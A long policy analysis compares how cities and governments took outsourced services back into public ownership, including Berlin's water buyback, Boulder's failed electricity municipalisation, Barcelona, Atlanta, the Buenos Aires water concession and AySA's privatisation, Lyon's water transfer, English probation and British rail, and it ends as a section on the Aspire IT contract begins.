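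Under the decision rule for revocation, Berlin's compensation was high and its transition costs were very low. The buyback cost about €350 per resident, while the transition in Paris cost about €13. The amounts are not directly comparable, because Berlin bought shares that earn a profit. Still, Berlin's figure shows how much a city may have to pay if it sells part of a utility and cannot wait for the agreement to end.

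### Why water became cheaper

Berlin's water customers got lower prices, but Germany's federal competition authority had ordered them before the parliament approved the buyback. In June 2012, the authority announced that BWB had to cut its drinking water revenue, before taxes and duties, by 18% in 2012 and by an average of 17% in 2013 to 2015, both compared with 2011 (Bundeskartellamt, 2012). Together the cuts were worth about €254m.

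The authority had opened the case in March 2010, almost a year before the referendum. It asked for data from all 38 German cities with more than 200,000 people, and in the end compared Berlin with Hamburg, Munich and Cologne. BWB argued that it had special costs, but its water was plentiful and easy to reach, and its customers lived close together. The authority accepted only one major reason for higher prices, the cost of repairing the network in East Berlin after reunification. One of its officials told the parliament's committee that the high prices came mainly from the group of costs that includes the return on capital and depreciation, the same items that the 1999 agreement had made so generous.

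The case also offered the city a way to lower customers' prices without compensating the investors. Lederer explained that clause 23.7 of the city's contract was not supposed to apply if federal law forced the price down. But Berlin's economics ministry had encouraged the authority to investigate, and another official warned that the investors might claim compensation anyway because the city had prompted the case. The investors did take this position, so Sudhof expected a third arbitration case.

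BWB fought the order in court. According to the Greens, its managers did not need the supervisory board's approval to do so. The Bundeskartellamt reported that the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf rejected the appeal in February 2014 and confirmed both the method and the finding that BWB's revenue was too high. By then the city had owned all of BWB for a few weeks, and the utility was still defending prices that the parliament itself considered too high.

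The lower prices are therefore not evidence that public ownership made water cheaper, because the order applied to BWB whoever owned it and took effect immediately, before the appeal was over. The buyback may have changed who paid for the cuts. If the investors had stayed and won their arbitration case, the city would have had to pay them much of what customers saved. Buying the shares removed that risk, although the city may have paid more for them as a result.

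### The same company with a different owner

BWB, which ran Berlin's water, remained a public institution throughout, and the investors held their shares in the company above it. So when they sold, the operating staff kept the same employer, and nobody had to find a new billing system or inventory the network. KPMG notes that BWB's managers stayed too. According to Schaefer and Warm, BWB had 4,500 employees and about 3.5 million customers.

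The partial sale therefore reduced the city's control much more than its capacity to run the water system. The investors could choose the chair and collect a guaranteed return, but the engineers who knew the network worked for BWB, so the city could regain the right to direct them by buying the investors out. If the investors had moved planning or computing into their own head offices, as the contractors in Paris had done with their information systems, the city would have got less for the same €1.2bn or more.

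Continuity also preserved some of what the campaigners had wanted to change. The law on how BWB calculates its charges stayed in force after the investors left, and the Senate could still decide how far above the minimum to set the rate of return. The city now had even more reason to set it high, because it received the whole profit and needed part of it for the loan. In Lobina and colleagues' terms, Berlin's return to public ownership is closer to progressive than transformative.

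Customers still began to benefit from the cartel order soon afterwards. According to the Bundeskartellamt, BWB had granted credits for 2012 by February 2014 and was due to grant those for 2013 that year. Many landlords had refused to pass the credits on while the case was in court, so some tenants had to wait for the ruling before their bills fell.

The debt was large but manageable for a utility of this size. In 2012 BWB had an income of €1.29bn and made a profit of €125m. Borrowing the full €1.3bn over 30 years at 2.6% would cost about €63m a year, roughly 5% of that income or half of that profit. BWB also planned to invest at least €250m a year. These amounts leave some room for lower prices, but any cut the Senate makes leaves less money to repay the loan, renew pipes or support the city's budget.

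## Attempts that stalled, went to court or were undone

Paris and Berlin both completed their takeovers, so they can't show on their own what made completion possible. If nine in ten cities that took back a water service had hired consultants first, that would not show that consultants help, because nine in ten of the cities that failed may have hired them too. Failed and contested attempts provide the missing comparison. However, the well-known cases mostly involve large cities and determined opponents, so they probably exaggerate how bitter a typical attempt is.

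### Boulder: ten years without a price

Boulder, a Colorado city of about 108,000 people, gets its electricity from Xcel Energy, an investor-owned utility. On 10 August 2010 the city council decided to set up a municipal utility instead of putting a new franchise with Xcel to the voters, according to the City of Boulder's *Settlement Agreement* (2020). A main motive was to cut the city's carbon emissions.

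A franchise of this kind gives a utility the right to use city streets for its poles and cables. After Boulder let its franchise lapse, Xcel still owned the whole network and kept selling electricity. Paris, by contrast, already owned its pipes when its water leases expired. Boulder was attempting a first takeover rather than a return, but it faced the same problem as any city that has to buy from an unwilling owner.

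American cities can use condemnation, in which a public body forces an owner to sell and a court sets the price. But in 2015 a state court ruled that Colorado's utility regulator first had to approve how Boulder would separate its part of the network from the rest of Xcel's system. According to *Muni 101*, a timeline by the local news site Boulder Beat, the city and Xcel did not file their final list of agreements with the regulator until October 2018. A year later, the regulator approved the separation of most of the assets, but not of those inside the substations.

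Meanwhile the city kept raising its offer, from $68.5m in April 2019 to $82m in June, when it also filed for condemnation, and $94m in November. According to The Bond Buyer's *Boulder voters call off quest for municipal electric utility*, Xcel and the city estimated in 2019 that buyout costs could reach $900m. That figure presumably covers more than the existing wires, so it isn't comparable with the offers. Still, a 30-year loan at 4% would cost about $5m a year for $94m and $52m a year for $900m, and a council can't work out whether a takeover makes financial sense when its largest cost is that uncertain.

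Boulder spent heavily just to find out what the takeover would cost. A 2011 feasibility study had allowed $3m for legal fees. Boulder Beat's *Boulder ends 10-year municipalization effort as voters OK historic deal with Xcel* (2020) reports that the city had spent $28.75m by the time voters ended the attempt in November 2020, and that its staff thought a final estimate was still at least two years away. That is about $265 per resident without taking over any of the grid, whereas Paris's completed transition cost about €13 per resident.

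By then the money had almost run out. Canary Media's *As costs rack up in Boulder's push to split with Xcel* reports that voters had approved $30.6m in total and that the city expected to spend another $5m to $20m on litigation just to settle the price. The project would have had to borrow $2.2m from the city's general fund to get through the following year.

Canary Media describes Xcel as fighting the separation at every step. Xcel had also financed the campaign against the original 2011 ballot measures, which passed narrowly. A company in this position can benefit from court cases even if it loses them, because it keeps its customers and income for as long as the dispute lasts. Meanwhile, the city pays lawyers and engineers and gets nothing until the end.

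The settlement gave Xcel a new 20-year franchise, but Boulder may leave at several points and keeps the engineering work it has paid for. According to Canary Media, the agreement could move the city towards its goal of 100% clean electricity by 2030 faster than Xcel's plans for its other Colorado customers. Boulder got part of what it had wanted, probably because it had threatened to leave. That threat may be less effective next time, because Xcel now knows roughly how much the city will spend before it gives up.

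Some residents thought the council had not been open enough when it negotiated the deal. Boulder Weekly's *The inside story of how Boulder and Xcel reached a settlement* describes how the newspaper asked for the messages between the city and Xcel and had to raise money from readers because the city wanted $1,050 to find and review them.

### Barcelona: a contract until 2047

Barcelona's attempt depended on a court declaring the existing contract void. In 2012 the metropolitan authority, which covers Barcelona and the surrounding towns, set up a public-private company with the city's long-standing private water supplier, Agbar, without holding a tender. Agbar received 70% of the shares, the authority kept 15%, and an investment company took the rest. The contract runs for 35 years.

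Ada Colau became mayor in 2015 and wanted the water service to be public. In March 2016 the High Court of Catalonia annulled the mixed company because the authority should have held a tender. If that ruling had stood, the authority could have taken the service back without terminating the contract, which had 31 years left. But Agbar and the authority appealed, and in November 2019 Spain's Supreme Court upheld the arrangement. It accepted the authority's reasons for negotiating only with Agbar, which already ran the service and owned assets the service needed.

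According to the economic theory of contracts, an incumbent's assets and experience give it a practical advantage when its contract comes up for renewal. In Barcelona, they also became a legal reason for not inviting competitors.

Barcelona had planned a citizens' vote on water management in 2018, but Agbar challenged the plan in court and a majority of the council voted against it. Even a clear win might have changed little, because the contract belonged to the metropolitan authority and the city also needed the support of neighbouring towns.

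After the Supreme Court's ruling, the authority could still have ended the contract early, but it would have had to compensate the company for more than 25 years of remaining business. The mixed company was still in place when Colau left office in 2023. The city could not do what Paris or Berlin had done, because its contract was not close to expiring and its partner did not want to sell.

### Berlin's electricity grid: 21,000 votes short

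On 3 November 2013 Berliners voted on a law to set up a public company that would bid for the city's electricity grid, then run by Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company. The law won 83% of the votes cast, but it also needed yes votes from 25% of the electorate, a threshold that the 2011 water referendum had passed. It got 24.2% and failed by about 21,000 votes.

The date of the vote probably decided the result. The campaigners wanted it held on the same day as the federal election in September, when more than 70% of the electorate voted. The city government chose a separate Sunday six weeks later, and turnout was about 29%. With 83% in favour, the law would have passed if turnout had been above roughly 30%.

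The city tried to get the grid anyway. Vattenfall's concession expired at the end of 2014, and the city entered its own new company, Berlin Energie, in the competition for the next one. German energy law requires a city to choose its grid operator in a fair procedure, so Berlin could not simply choose itself, as Paris had done with water. The city selected Berlin Energie in 2019, but Vattenfall went to court and stopped the handover. Part of the dispute was whether a company that had never run a grid could show that it was able to run one.

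This is hard for a public body that has delegated everything, because it must prove it can do the work before taking it over, but it gains most of the relevant experience by doing it.

Vattenfall offered to sell in October 2020, and in 2021 the city bought the grid company for about €2.1bn. The employees came with it, so the city gained experienced staff, as it had when it bought Berlin's water utility. By then Vattenfall had run the grid for six and a half years after its concession expired. Defeat in the referendum only delayed public ownership, because the city still had another route and enough political support to keep trying.

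### Atlanta: what the reversal did and did not cost

Atlanta ended its 20-year water contract after about four years. United Water, a subsidiary of Suez, took over the city's drinking water service in January 1999 for about $21m a year. The city expected to save about $20m a year but saved about half that. Residents complained about discoloured water and slow repairs. United Water said the network was in much worse condition than the city had told it, and asked for tens of millions of dollars more.

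If United Water was right, the city had not known what it was handing over. The contractor's work would also have been hard to judge, because nobody could tell which leaks it had inherited and which it had failed to prevent. In January 2003 Mayor Shirley Franklin announced that the city and United Water would end the contract by agreement, and the city took over that spring. Atlanta had its water service back within months, whereas Boulder spent a decade trying to buy its grid. Atlanta already owned its network, and a contractor that said it was losing money had little reason to fight to keep the contract for its remaining 16 years.

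Large price rises followed. In 2008, for example, the council approved four yearly increases of 27.5%, 12.5%, 12.5% and 12%, which compound to 81%. Most of the money was for sewers, which United Water had never run, rather than for taking the water service back. Federal court settlements of 1998 and 1999 required Atlanta to stop sewage from overflowing into its rivers, in a programme that cost more than $3bn. The city had agreed to the first settlement before the water contract began.

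By a rough calculation, the reversal could explain only a small part of the increase. Borrowing $3bn for 30 years at 4% costs about $173m a year. If ending the contract had also cost the city the full $20m a year it had originally hoped to save, that would be about a tenth of the two costs combined. The real share was probably smaller, because United Water never delivered the full saving.

The drinking water network also needed repairs, and responsibility for those is harder to divide. Some of the damage dated from before 1999, and some may have resulted from four years of cheap maintenance. The reversal caused none of the damage, but it meant the city had to pay for the repairs itself.

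### Buenos Aires: a bill nine years later

Argentina ended its largest water concession in 2006 but did not learn the cost until 2015. The 30-year concession dated from 1993 and covered water and sewers in Buenos Aires and its suburbs. Suez controlled the operator, Aguas Argentinas, with nearly 40% of the shares, Agbar had 25%, and the smaller shareholders included Vivendi and the British company Anglian Water, according to ABC Color's *Dos grupos compiten por la privatización de la mayor distribuidora de agua* (2026).

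In January 2002, during a severe economic crisis, Argentina ended the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar and froze the prices of public services. Aguas Argentinas earned pesos but owed much of its debt in dollars, so its debt became far larger relative to its income. The foreign shareholders began arbitration in 2003. In March 2006 President Néstor Kirchner's government terminated the contract, citing poor service in some areas and a failure to make promised investments. It created a state company, Agua y Saneamientos Argentinos (AySA), to take over.

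The shareholders could bring their case because Argentina had signed investment treaties with France, Spain and the United Kingdom. Such a treaty protects each country's investors in the other. It normally entitles them to compensation for expropriation and to "fair and equitable treatment", a vague standard that arbitrators have to interpret. An investor who believes a government has broken these promises can take it to arbitration without going through its courts. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. ICSID's member states must enforce the financial part of an award as if it were a final judgment of their own courts.

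In 2010 the tribunal found that Argentina had acted unfairly before the termination, when it refused to adjust prices as the concession's rules required and pressed the company to renegotiate. It did not treat the termination itself as an expropriation. Argentina argued that the crisis and its residents' right to water had left it no choice. The tribunal thought Argentina could have protected poor households with subsidies or a special tariff while letting other customers' prices rise.

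In 2015 the arbitrators ordered Argentina to pay the foreign shareholders about $405m, and in 2017 an ICSID committee rejected Argentina's request to annul the award. The concession company had dropped out of the case in 2006, although iProfesional's *Las dos empresas que pelean con quedarse con el control de AySA* describes the outcome as a victory for the company.

Tribunals usually set such awards by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the state had kept its promises. Suppose an investor's stake would have been worth $100m if prices had followed the contract, but a price freeze reduced it to $20m. The government then terminates the contract for poor performance, believing it owes nothing. If a tribunal later finds that the freeze violated the treaty, it can award the $80m difference. With interest at 4% for nine years, the total is about $114m.

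A government can therefore owe compensation under a treaty long after it has revoked a contract. This makes the decision rule for revocation harder to use, because the compensation may depend on how arbitrators judge events from years before the termination. A government can have a good case for ending a contract and still lose money over its earlier conduct. A city that ends a contract with a domestic company does not usually face this risk, since these treaties protect only foreign investors.

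### Selling the service again

AySA is now for sale. Javier Milei became president in December 2023, and a law passed the following year put AySA on a list of state companies the government could privatise. The Boletín Oficial (2025), Argentina's official gazette, records the economy ministry's proposal to sell the state's entire 90% stake; employees own the other 10%. Bidding opened in May 2026, according to *Call for Bids to Privatize AySA* (2026), a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval.

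Infobae's *Privatización de AySA* (2026) reports that two groups submitted financial offers and that the government accepted the higher one, $340.2m, on 22 October. The winning consortium includes two Argentine companies, a Brazilian water operator and a Dutch investment vehicle. Its concession would last 30 years, could be extended by ten, and would require about $15bn of investment. The network would remain state property. The parties were due to sign on 13 November, but the buyers' lawyers asked for more time to study the documents, and the government moved the date to 17 December. The new owners expected to take control in January or February 2027.

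The economy ministry justifies the sale by AySA's record. In a statement quoted in Crónica's *Privatización de AySA*, it says that the company received more than $13.4bn from the Treasury between 2006 and 2023, that a third of its area still lacks access to water and sewers, that 42% of the water is unaccounted for, and that the share of unpaid bills rose from 4% to 16%. As the seller, the ministry has an obvious reason to make public operation look bad. The $13.4bn comes to about $53 a year for each of the 14 million people AySA serves. The total does not separate money for new pipes from money that kept bills low, and a private operator charging the same rates would also have needed subsidies. Losing 42% of the water is harder to excuse, although some of those losses may date from before 2006.

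Abel (2026), in *Una historia de la privatización de AySA*, points out that the sale recovers only a fraction of what the state put in. That fraction is about 2.5%, but it is not very informative, because a buyer pays for expected profits and not for what the seller has spent. More strikingly, the state would receive less from the second private owners than the roughly $405m that an arbitration tribunal ordered Argentina to pay the first owners' foreign shareholders. The government had hoped for about $450m from the sale, according to La Gaceta's *Privatización AySA*. It told the Senate that the winning bid was within a state bank's valuation range, Río Negro's *Privatizaciones* reports.

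La Gaceta also reports that the winners already do business with AySA. Since 2009, one of them, Transclor, has been the only supplier of a chemical that AySA uses to purify water. Transclor's owner is also a partner in the electricity distributor Edenor, whose largest customer is AySA. Another member of the consortium does work for AySA. The new owners could therefore earn money as suppliers even if the water company made little profit. Auditors in Paris criticised the private distributors for similar dealings with their subsidiaries. Argentina's regulator will need enough staff and information to check what AySA pays these suppliers.

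This time the legal resistance comes from opponents of privatisation. In June 2026 a court in La Plata, the capital of Buenos Aires province, granted the provincial ombudsman an injunction barring AySA from cutting investment, postponing works or relaxing controls in the 26 municipalities outside the city of Buenos Aires (El Comercio Online, *Una cautelar limita cambios en AySA en medio de su eventual privatización*, 2026). In September a provincial appeal court ruled against the privatisation and sent the case to the federal courts (La Nación, *Un tribunal bonaerense frenó la privatización de AySA*, 2026). The government kept to its timetable because, in its view, the injunction did not expressly suspend the tender (Sanguinetti, *El Gobierno confronta con la Justicia bonaerense y sostiene la privatización*, 2026).

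A federal judge returned the case to the provincial court in La Plata on 26 November 2026 because an appeal over jurisdiction was still pending, according to Diario Huarpe's *Fallo judicial suspendió la venta de acciones de AySA*. The next day the judge in La Plata suspended the sale, as Minuto Uno's *Revés para el gobierno de Javier Milei* also reports. His order went further than the June injunction, which had dealt with investment, works and controls. As of late November, the government had chosen a buyer but could not transfer the shares until the extent of AySA's environmental liabilities was clear.

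AySA has its own staff, accounts and computer systems, so it can change owners without much disruption. The same feature made it easy for Berlin to buy back its water utility. Keeping a service in a self-contained company therefore makes the service easier for a city to take back, but also easier for a later government to sell.

Another reversal could be more expensive. The new concession would last until at least 2056. Argentina signed an investment treaty with the Netherlands in 1992, and if the Dutch member of the consortium qualifies for protection under it, a future government that ended the concession might again have to defend itself in arbitration.

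### Which obstacles were fatal

| Case | Legal | Financial | Informational | Electoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder | Regulator's approval needed before condemnation | Approved money nearly spent | Price still unknown after ten years | Voters chose the settlement |
| Barcelona | Supreme Court upheld the contract | Compensation for 28 years | None decisive | Council rejected a citizens' vote |
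| Berlin grid | Courts stopped the award to the city's company | About €2.1bn to buy the grid | City's company had no experience | Referendum missed the 25% threshold |
| Atlanta | None decisive | Repairs and a sewer programme | Condition of the network disputed | None decisive |
| Buenos Aires | Arbitration after the takeover | $405m award and Treasury transfers | None decisive | Later government chose to sell |

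Only legal and electoral obstacles stopped an attempt on their own. The Supreme Court's ruling left Barcelona with a valid contract, and Berlin's campaigners won a large majority but missed the 25% threshold. Other routes remained, however. Berlin later bought its grid, and Barcelona's metropolitan authority could have paid to leave its contract early. A legal defeat often leaves a public body with a financial problem, because it may still be able to pay to end a contract that it cannot have declared void.

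High costs alone did not stop anyone. Berlin paid about €2.1bn for its grid, and Atlanta took over its water service while facing a sewer bill of more than $3bn. Both city governments could estimate what they would have to pay and had a way to raise the money. Boulder spent far less, but it took years of legal proceedings to learn the price, and these used up the money voters had approved. No single one of these problems would necessarily have ended Boulder's attempt. If the regulator had settled the separation in 2012, the city might have known the price while it still had most of its budget.

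Missing information alone never stopped a takeover either. Atlanta took back a network whose condition was in dispute and found out what was wrong with it afterwards, which it could do because it owned the pipes and the contractor agreed to leave. Where the incumbent owns the assets and wants to stay, as Xcel did, the public body has to settle the same questions before the takeover, and the incumbent has most of the information.

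## Official audits of later transfers: Lyon water, probation and rail

Official auditors can demand contracts, accounts and staff records that outsiders rarely see, and the organisation they examine can usually respond to their findings before publication. They are therefore good at finding the unpaid invoices and empty posts that supporters of a takeover tend to leave out. They are less able to show whether the takeover was a mistake, because they usually compare an organisation's results with its own targets or earlier performance, not with a similar service that kept its contractor. They also concentrate on spending and procedure, and sometimes they come too early to see much else, as in Lyon, where they started work in May 2023, less than five months after the water service changed hands.

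### Lyon: an exit written into the contract

The Métropole de Lyon, the authority for Lyon and its suburbs, moved its water service from Veolia to a public operator on 1 January 2023. The service has about 380,000 customer accounts and supplies nearly 1.4 million people. The most detailed account of the transfer is *Rapport d'observations définitives et ses réponses* (2024) by the Chambre régionale des comptes Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, the local counterpart of the audit chamber that examined Paris.

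Lyon had considered public operation ten years earlier. In 2012 it had four water contracts with three private firms, and its consultants found that cost did not clearly favour public or private operation. They warned that a public operator would face a difficult transition, particularly over staff and computer systems, and that replacing four contracts at once made this worse. Lyon ended all four in 2015 and awarded Veolia a single eight-year lease, at a price about 20% lower. Veolia therefore had to merge the four operations, whereas in Paris the public operator had to combine two firms' incompatible systems while taking over from them.

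Lyon wanted to be free to take the service back when the new lease ended, so it set the handover terms in the contract. Veolia had to run the service through a separate company with its own staff and equipment, and keep the operating software technically independent of its other business. The data belonged to Lyon, which had access to a copy that Veolia updated daily. At the end of the lease, Veolia had to hand over complete databases in documented formats, transfer the rights to use the software, and help the public operator set up its own systems. A closing agreement would add penalties if Veolia failed to meet these obligations.

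Lyon also kept staff who could use these rights. Nine officials supervised the lease, and Lyon commissioned an audit of Veolia's accounts almost every year. Paris had almost nobody to do this in 2001.

Less preparation went into the decision to leave. A new majority won the 2020 elections, and the council voted that December to take the service back. The auditors call this a political choice and point out that the last full study of public operation dated from 2012. They praised much of how Lyon carried out the transfer, but they did not find that public operation was better value than another lease. The Métropole de Lyon nevertheless announced in a press release, *Eau publique du Grand Lyon* (2024), that the audit had validated the takeover.

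Lyon took just over two years from the vote to the takeover. By August 2021 it had listed the jobs hardest to fill, such as those in the control room, and had agreed with Veolia and the unions on how to negotiate the employees' terms. It hired a director in October 2021 and created the new operator in January 2022, which gave a small team a year to prepare before the operator had to supply any water.

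Of the 283 employees of Veolia's local company, 252 (89%) joined the public operator, compared with 45% in Paris. Only 17 refused to move, though eight of them were managers. The comparison with Paris makes Lyon's transfer look somewhat more complete than it was, because the 283 exclude the parent-company staff who had done most of the administrative work, while the Paris figure includes staff who split their time between contracts. Lyon's operator had to build its own administration, and it started with 305 employees for 369 posts.

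The software for running the waterworks and the network moved to the public operator, but the billing and customer software did not. Veolia's central teams ran much of it, and Lyon could not have a replacement ready before 2025, which the auditors blame on the complexity of the project rather than a lack of planning. Lyon therefore gave Veolia a temporary contract without competition, as Paris had done with its outgoing firms. It agreed to pay €2m a year for the software and €13.50 for each telephone call Veolia answered, or about €3m a year for the expected 220,000 calls.

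New computer systems and procedures cost an estimated €10.2m, or about €7 per resident. Two years of the temporary contract add roughly €10m, for a total of about €14 per resident, close to the €13 in Paris. That total overstates the cost of leaving Veolia, because Lyon would have needed people to answer the telephone anyway. About €4m of the €10.2m also went on customer software that Lyon would have had to replace even with a private operator. Still, Lyon's preparation seems to have made the handover smoother but not much cheaper.

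The water supply continued without any notable incident. The problems were administrative, as they had been in Paris. Veolia's list of purchases left out many small items, so the operator had to buy them in a hurry while it was still setting up its main contracts. It signed 184 contracts in seven months, and in late August 2023 about 400 supplier invoices were still unpaid.

Collecting money from customers was also difficult. Everyone who paid by direct debit had to give the new operator permission to take the money. At the end of 2022, 65% of customers paid this way, and by August 2023, 55% had signed up again. Some customers paid Veolia by mistake, including managers of large buildings, who waited for a refund before paying the new operator. The share of unpaid bills rose by several percentage points, though the auditors expected it to return to normal in 2024. Unfilled posts and slow purchasing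 also delayed investment. In early 2023 Lyon was renewing 0.63% of its pipes a year instead of the planned 0.8%.

The price of water rose by 2.9% in 2023 and by 5.1% in 2024, when the formula in the old lease would have raised it by 6.9%. Eau publique du Grand Lyon's *Rapport du Directeur* (2025), the operator's own report for 2024, shows a 7% rise in its income from water sales and services, after adjusting for the end of the lease. The price increase would explain most of that rise. Neither the price increase nor the rise in income is strong evidence about efficiency, because the operator also took on work that Veolia had never done, such as major construction on the network.

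Lyon's contract helped most with the work it had placed in the separate company, whose people, records and operating software moved together. Lyon still depended on Veolia for billing and the call centre, which had stayed with the parent company. A department that also serves other cities is much harder to hand over than a database, which a clause can oblige a contractor to provide.

Lyon had other advantages besides the contract. About 98% of its water comes from a single well field and needs no treatment except chlorine, so the waterworks are relatively simple to run. Lyon also studied the earlier takeovers in Paris, Nice and Montpellier. Its results suggest that cities can learn from each other how to lose fewer staff and less data, even if later takeovers are no quicker.

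### Probation: back in public hands and short of staff

Probation staff in England and Wales supervise people who are serving sentences in the community or have left prison. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice split this work between a public National Probation Service, which supervised mainly high-risk offenders, and private-sector-led Community Rehabilitation Companies, which supervised the rest. The National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025) repeats the office's earlier conclusion that these reforms were poor value for money.

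The companies' contracts were due to run until early 2022. In July 2018 the ministry announced that it would end them early, but it planned to give outside organisations a large part of the work. It dropped that plan in June 2020, and the service returned to full public control in June 2021. More than 7,000 company employees joined a public service that already had about 11,000. The state had therefore kept a large organisation that knew the work and already supervised the most dangerous offenders.

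By most of the available measures, the service has since got worse.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Performance targets met | 50% (July 2021–March 2022) | 26% (2024–25) |
| Inspected cases with an adequate assessment of the risk of harm | 60% (2018–19) | 28% (2024) |
| Reoffending rate of supervised adults | 31% (April–June 2021) | 36% (July–September 2023) |
| Vacant probation officer posts | 14% (September 2021) | 21% (March 2025) |
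| Probation officers with four years' service or less | 28% (March 2021) | 38% (March 2025) |
| Staff leaving per year | 6.2% (March 2021) | 9.3% (March 2025) |

Some of these comparisons are weak because the number of targets rose from 16 to 27, the inspectors changed their methods, and reoffending was unusually low during the pandemic. The National Audit Office also did not assess how well the government carried out the 2021 transfer. Its report describes the condition of the service more clearly than it explains the causes.

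The split did some of the damage, because experienced officers left and the reunited service inherited severe staff shortages from both of its predecessors. But the inspectors' figure of 60% dates from 2018–19, when the service was already split, so the split can explain the later fall to 28% only if its effects took years to appear. That is possible, since training a probation officer takes up to 27 months and becoming experienced takes longer.

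Reunification brought more disruption and contributed to the loss of experienced staff. A £26m funding cut also made the service scale back digital tools meant to save officers' time. Its most serious mistake was in estimating its staffing needs. Although the state had employed probation officers throughout the split, it did not know how long their work took, and began to review this only after the takeover. In 2024 the service found that it had underestimated the staff needed to supervise offenders by about a third, or 5,400 full-time posts. By this estimate, it had only around half the supervising staff it needed.

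At a hearing of the Public Accounts Committee (2025), which examines government spending for Parliament, the ministry accepted that its initial staffing assessments had been inadequate. It partly blamed inherited problems and more complex cases.

The ministry has a point about the cases. The total caseload hardly changed after 2021, but the number of people in the community with a high or very high risk of causing serious harm rose from 19,399 in June 2021 to 36,413 in December 2024. Only qualified probation officers may supervise them, and the number of officers grew much more slowly, so such cases rose from about 4.4 per officer at reunification to 6.9 three and a half years later. The pandemic had also left a backlog of unpaid work and rehabilitation courses. When prisons then ran short of space, the government released more than 13,000 people early between October 2023 and June 2024 without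 giving the probation service extra resources to supervise them.

Comparing Wales with England helps to separate these causes, though only roughly. Wales reunited the supervision of offenders in December 2019, about 18 months before England. From January 2022 to April 2024, its officers had the lightest average workload of any region, at 104% of capacity, while four regions reached 126%. This might mean that the disruption caused by reunification fades with time, but Wales may also find it easier to recruit than places such as London, where more than a third of officer posts were vacant in March 2025.

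The service has coped partly by doing less. In an average month of 2024–25, 46 of its 108 local units were not carrying out all the required supervision work. Since April 2024, officers have generally stopped seeing people during the last third of their licence period, the part of a sentence served in the community after prison. Even with these cuts and more recruitment, the service expected to be 3,150 short of the roughly 15,000 supervising staff it needed in 2026–27. It now plans to reduce workloads by a quarter, partly with better software, including an AI tool that transcribes conversations.

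The service cost £1.45bn in 2023–24, or about £6,000 for each person under supervision. The ministry has promised a £700m funding increase and 1,300 new officers, according to Civil Service World's *Union calls for probation to be taken out of civil service control*. The union's proposal would mean another reorganisation. HM Inspectorate of Probation (2025) argues that recruitment alone will not improve quality, and that trained officers need operational stability rather than more processes.

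Parliament's Public Accounts Committee published *Efficiency and resilience of the Probation Service* (2026) in February. In May, its *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Justice* (2026) called the government's response inadequate on four of five recommendations, including those on workloads and staff training.

### Rail: an operator in reserve

Britain's railways show what a state can do when it keeps an organisation ready to take over. After privatisation in the 1990s, private firms ran passenger trains under franchises, but the government remained responsible for keeping the trains running if a franchise failed. It does this through an operator of last resort, a public company that can take over a train business at short notice. The government used this arrangement to take over the East Coast main line in 2018, after the private operator could no longer afford the payments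 it had promised. It then took over Northern in 2020, Southeastern in 2021, and, after months of cancelled trains, TransPennine Express in 2023.

Four English operators were therefore already public when the Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act became law in November 2024. The Act makes the emergency arrangement standard. As each remaining contract ends, a public company takes over the services instead of the contract going out to tender. South Western Railway was the first to transfer, on 25 May 2025, followed by c2c in July and Greater Anglia in October.

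The government's timetable at the time was for West Midlands Trains to move into public ownership in February 2026 and Govia Thameslink, the largest operator, at the end of May 2026. The other five were to follow by the end of 2027. On that timetable, at least nine of the 14 operators under contract to the Department for Transport would be public by late 2026.

The government does not have to compensate the private train operators for lost profits, because it waits for their contracts to end. Some contracts also let it leave at about three months' notice once a minimum term has passed. Three months would be far too short for a water service like Lyon's, but the state already has much of what it needs to run trains. Network Rail, a public body, owns the tracks and signals. Since the pandemic, the government has also taken most of the financial risk and paid the operators a fee, so their contracts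 came to resemble management contracts.

Regular tendering had made the train businesses easy to transfer between owners. Whenever a franchise changed hands, drivers, guards and controllers moved to the new firm, usually with the same trains and depots. They now move to a public company in the same way, so the state can take over each business whole, including its staff's knowledge.

The operator of last resort has a small staff that can oversee a train company's managers but cannot replace thousands of drivers and guards, so it depends on those employees staying. It also has to absorb ten companies in less than three years, after taking over four in the previous seven. Private leasing companies still own most of the trains, and passengers may not notice much difference. The government expected to save up to £150m a year in fees to private operators, but it is too early to tell whether public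 operation will make the trains cheaper or more reliable.

### What moves with the staff

All three transfers depended on employees moving with their work. In France, Article L1224-1 of the Labour Code keeps employment contracts in force when a business passes to a new employer. Britain's Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) regulations, known as TUPE, have a similar effect. These rules are meant to protect jobs and pay, but they also help the new employer keep knowledge that a contractor could never put into a database, such as a rail controller's experience of which points tend to fail in hot weather.

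These rules generally cover people who work mainly for the service. They are less likely to cover head-office staff who also serve other clients, and those were the people missing in both Paris and Lyon. Employees can also refuse to move, and managers can usually find another job more easily than other staff.

Lyon's lease also addressed the risk that the contractor, Veolia, would move its best people elsewhere before the handover. In the final year, Veolia could not change the size of the workforce by more than about 2% without Lyon's agreement, and it had to keep experienced engineers available for the central control system until the last day.

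| | Lyon water | Probation | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Two years from vote to takeover, at a known expiry date | Nearly three years for ending the contracts, one year for full public control | Known expiry dates, or about three months after a minimum term |
| Staff continuity | 89% of the local company's staff moved | More than 7,000 moved, but experienced officers left | Each operator's staff move together |
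| Retained capacity | Nine supervisors and a team for major works | Public service with about 11,000 staff | Operator of last resort, four public operators and Network Rail |
| Main gap | Billing software, call centre and administration | Qualified officers and reliable staffing estimates | Trains still belong mostly to leasing companies |

Probation had far more retained staff than Lyon and longer warning that the contracts would end, yet it had by far the worst results. This was partly because the public half of the service was already short of staff and had little capacity to spare for the other half. The work also became harder after the takeover, while Lyon's wells and pipes stayed much the same. An 89% transfer rate would not have solved the shortage, because the companies that handed over their staff were also short of qualified officers.

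## Direct evidence on withdrawing computer systems, algorithms and AI

Paris could take over its water pipes overnight, but it depended on the outgoing contractors' software for years. When a government outsources its computing, nearly everything it delegates is software of that kind, together with the people who understand it. Britain's tax authority and Post Office have spent years trying to leave outsourced computing contracts. Both are far behind their original plans and still rely heavily on contractors.

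### Aspire: leaving a £10bn contract

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, bought most of its computing through a contract called Aspire. HMRC's predecessor awarded the contract in 2004 to Capgemini, a French technology company, whose main subcontractors were Fujitsu and Accenture. The three firms ran most of the major tax systems, as well as data centres, networks and desktop computers. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014), Aspire had cost £7.9bn by March 2014 and accounted for 84% of HMRC's spending on technology.

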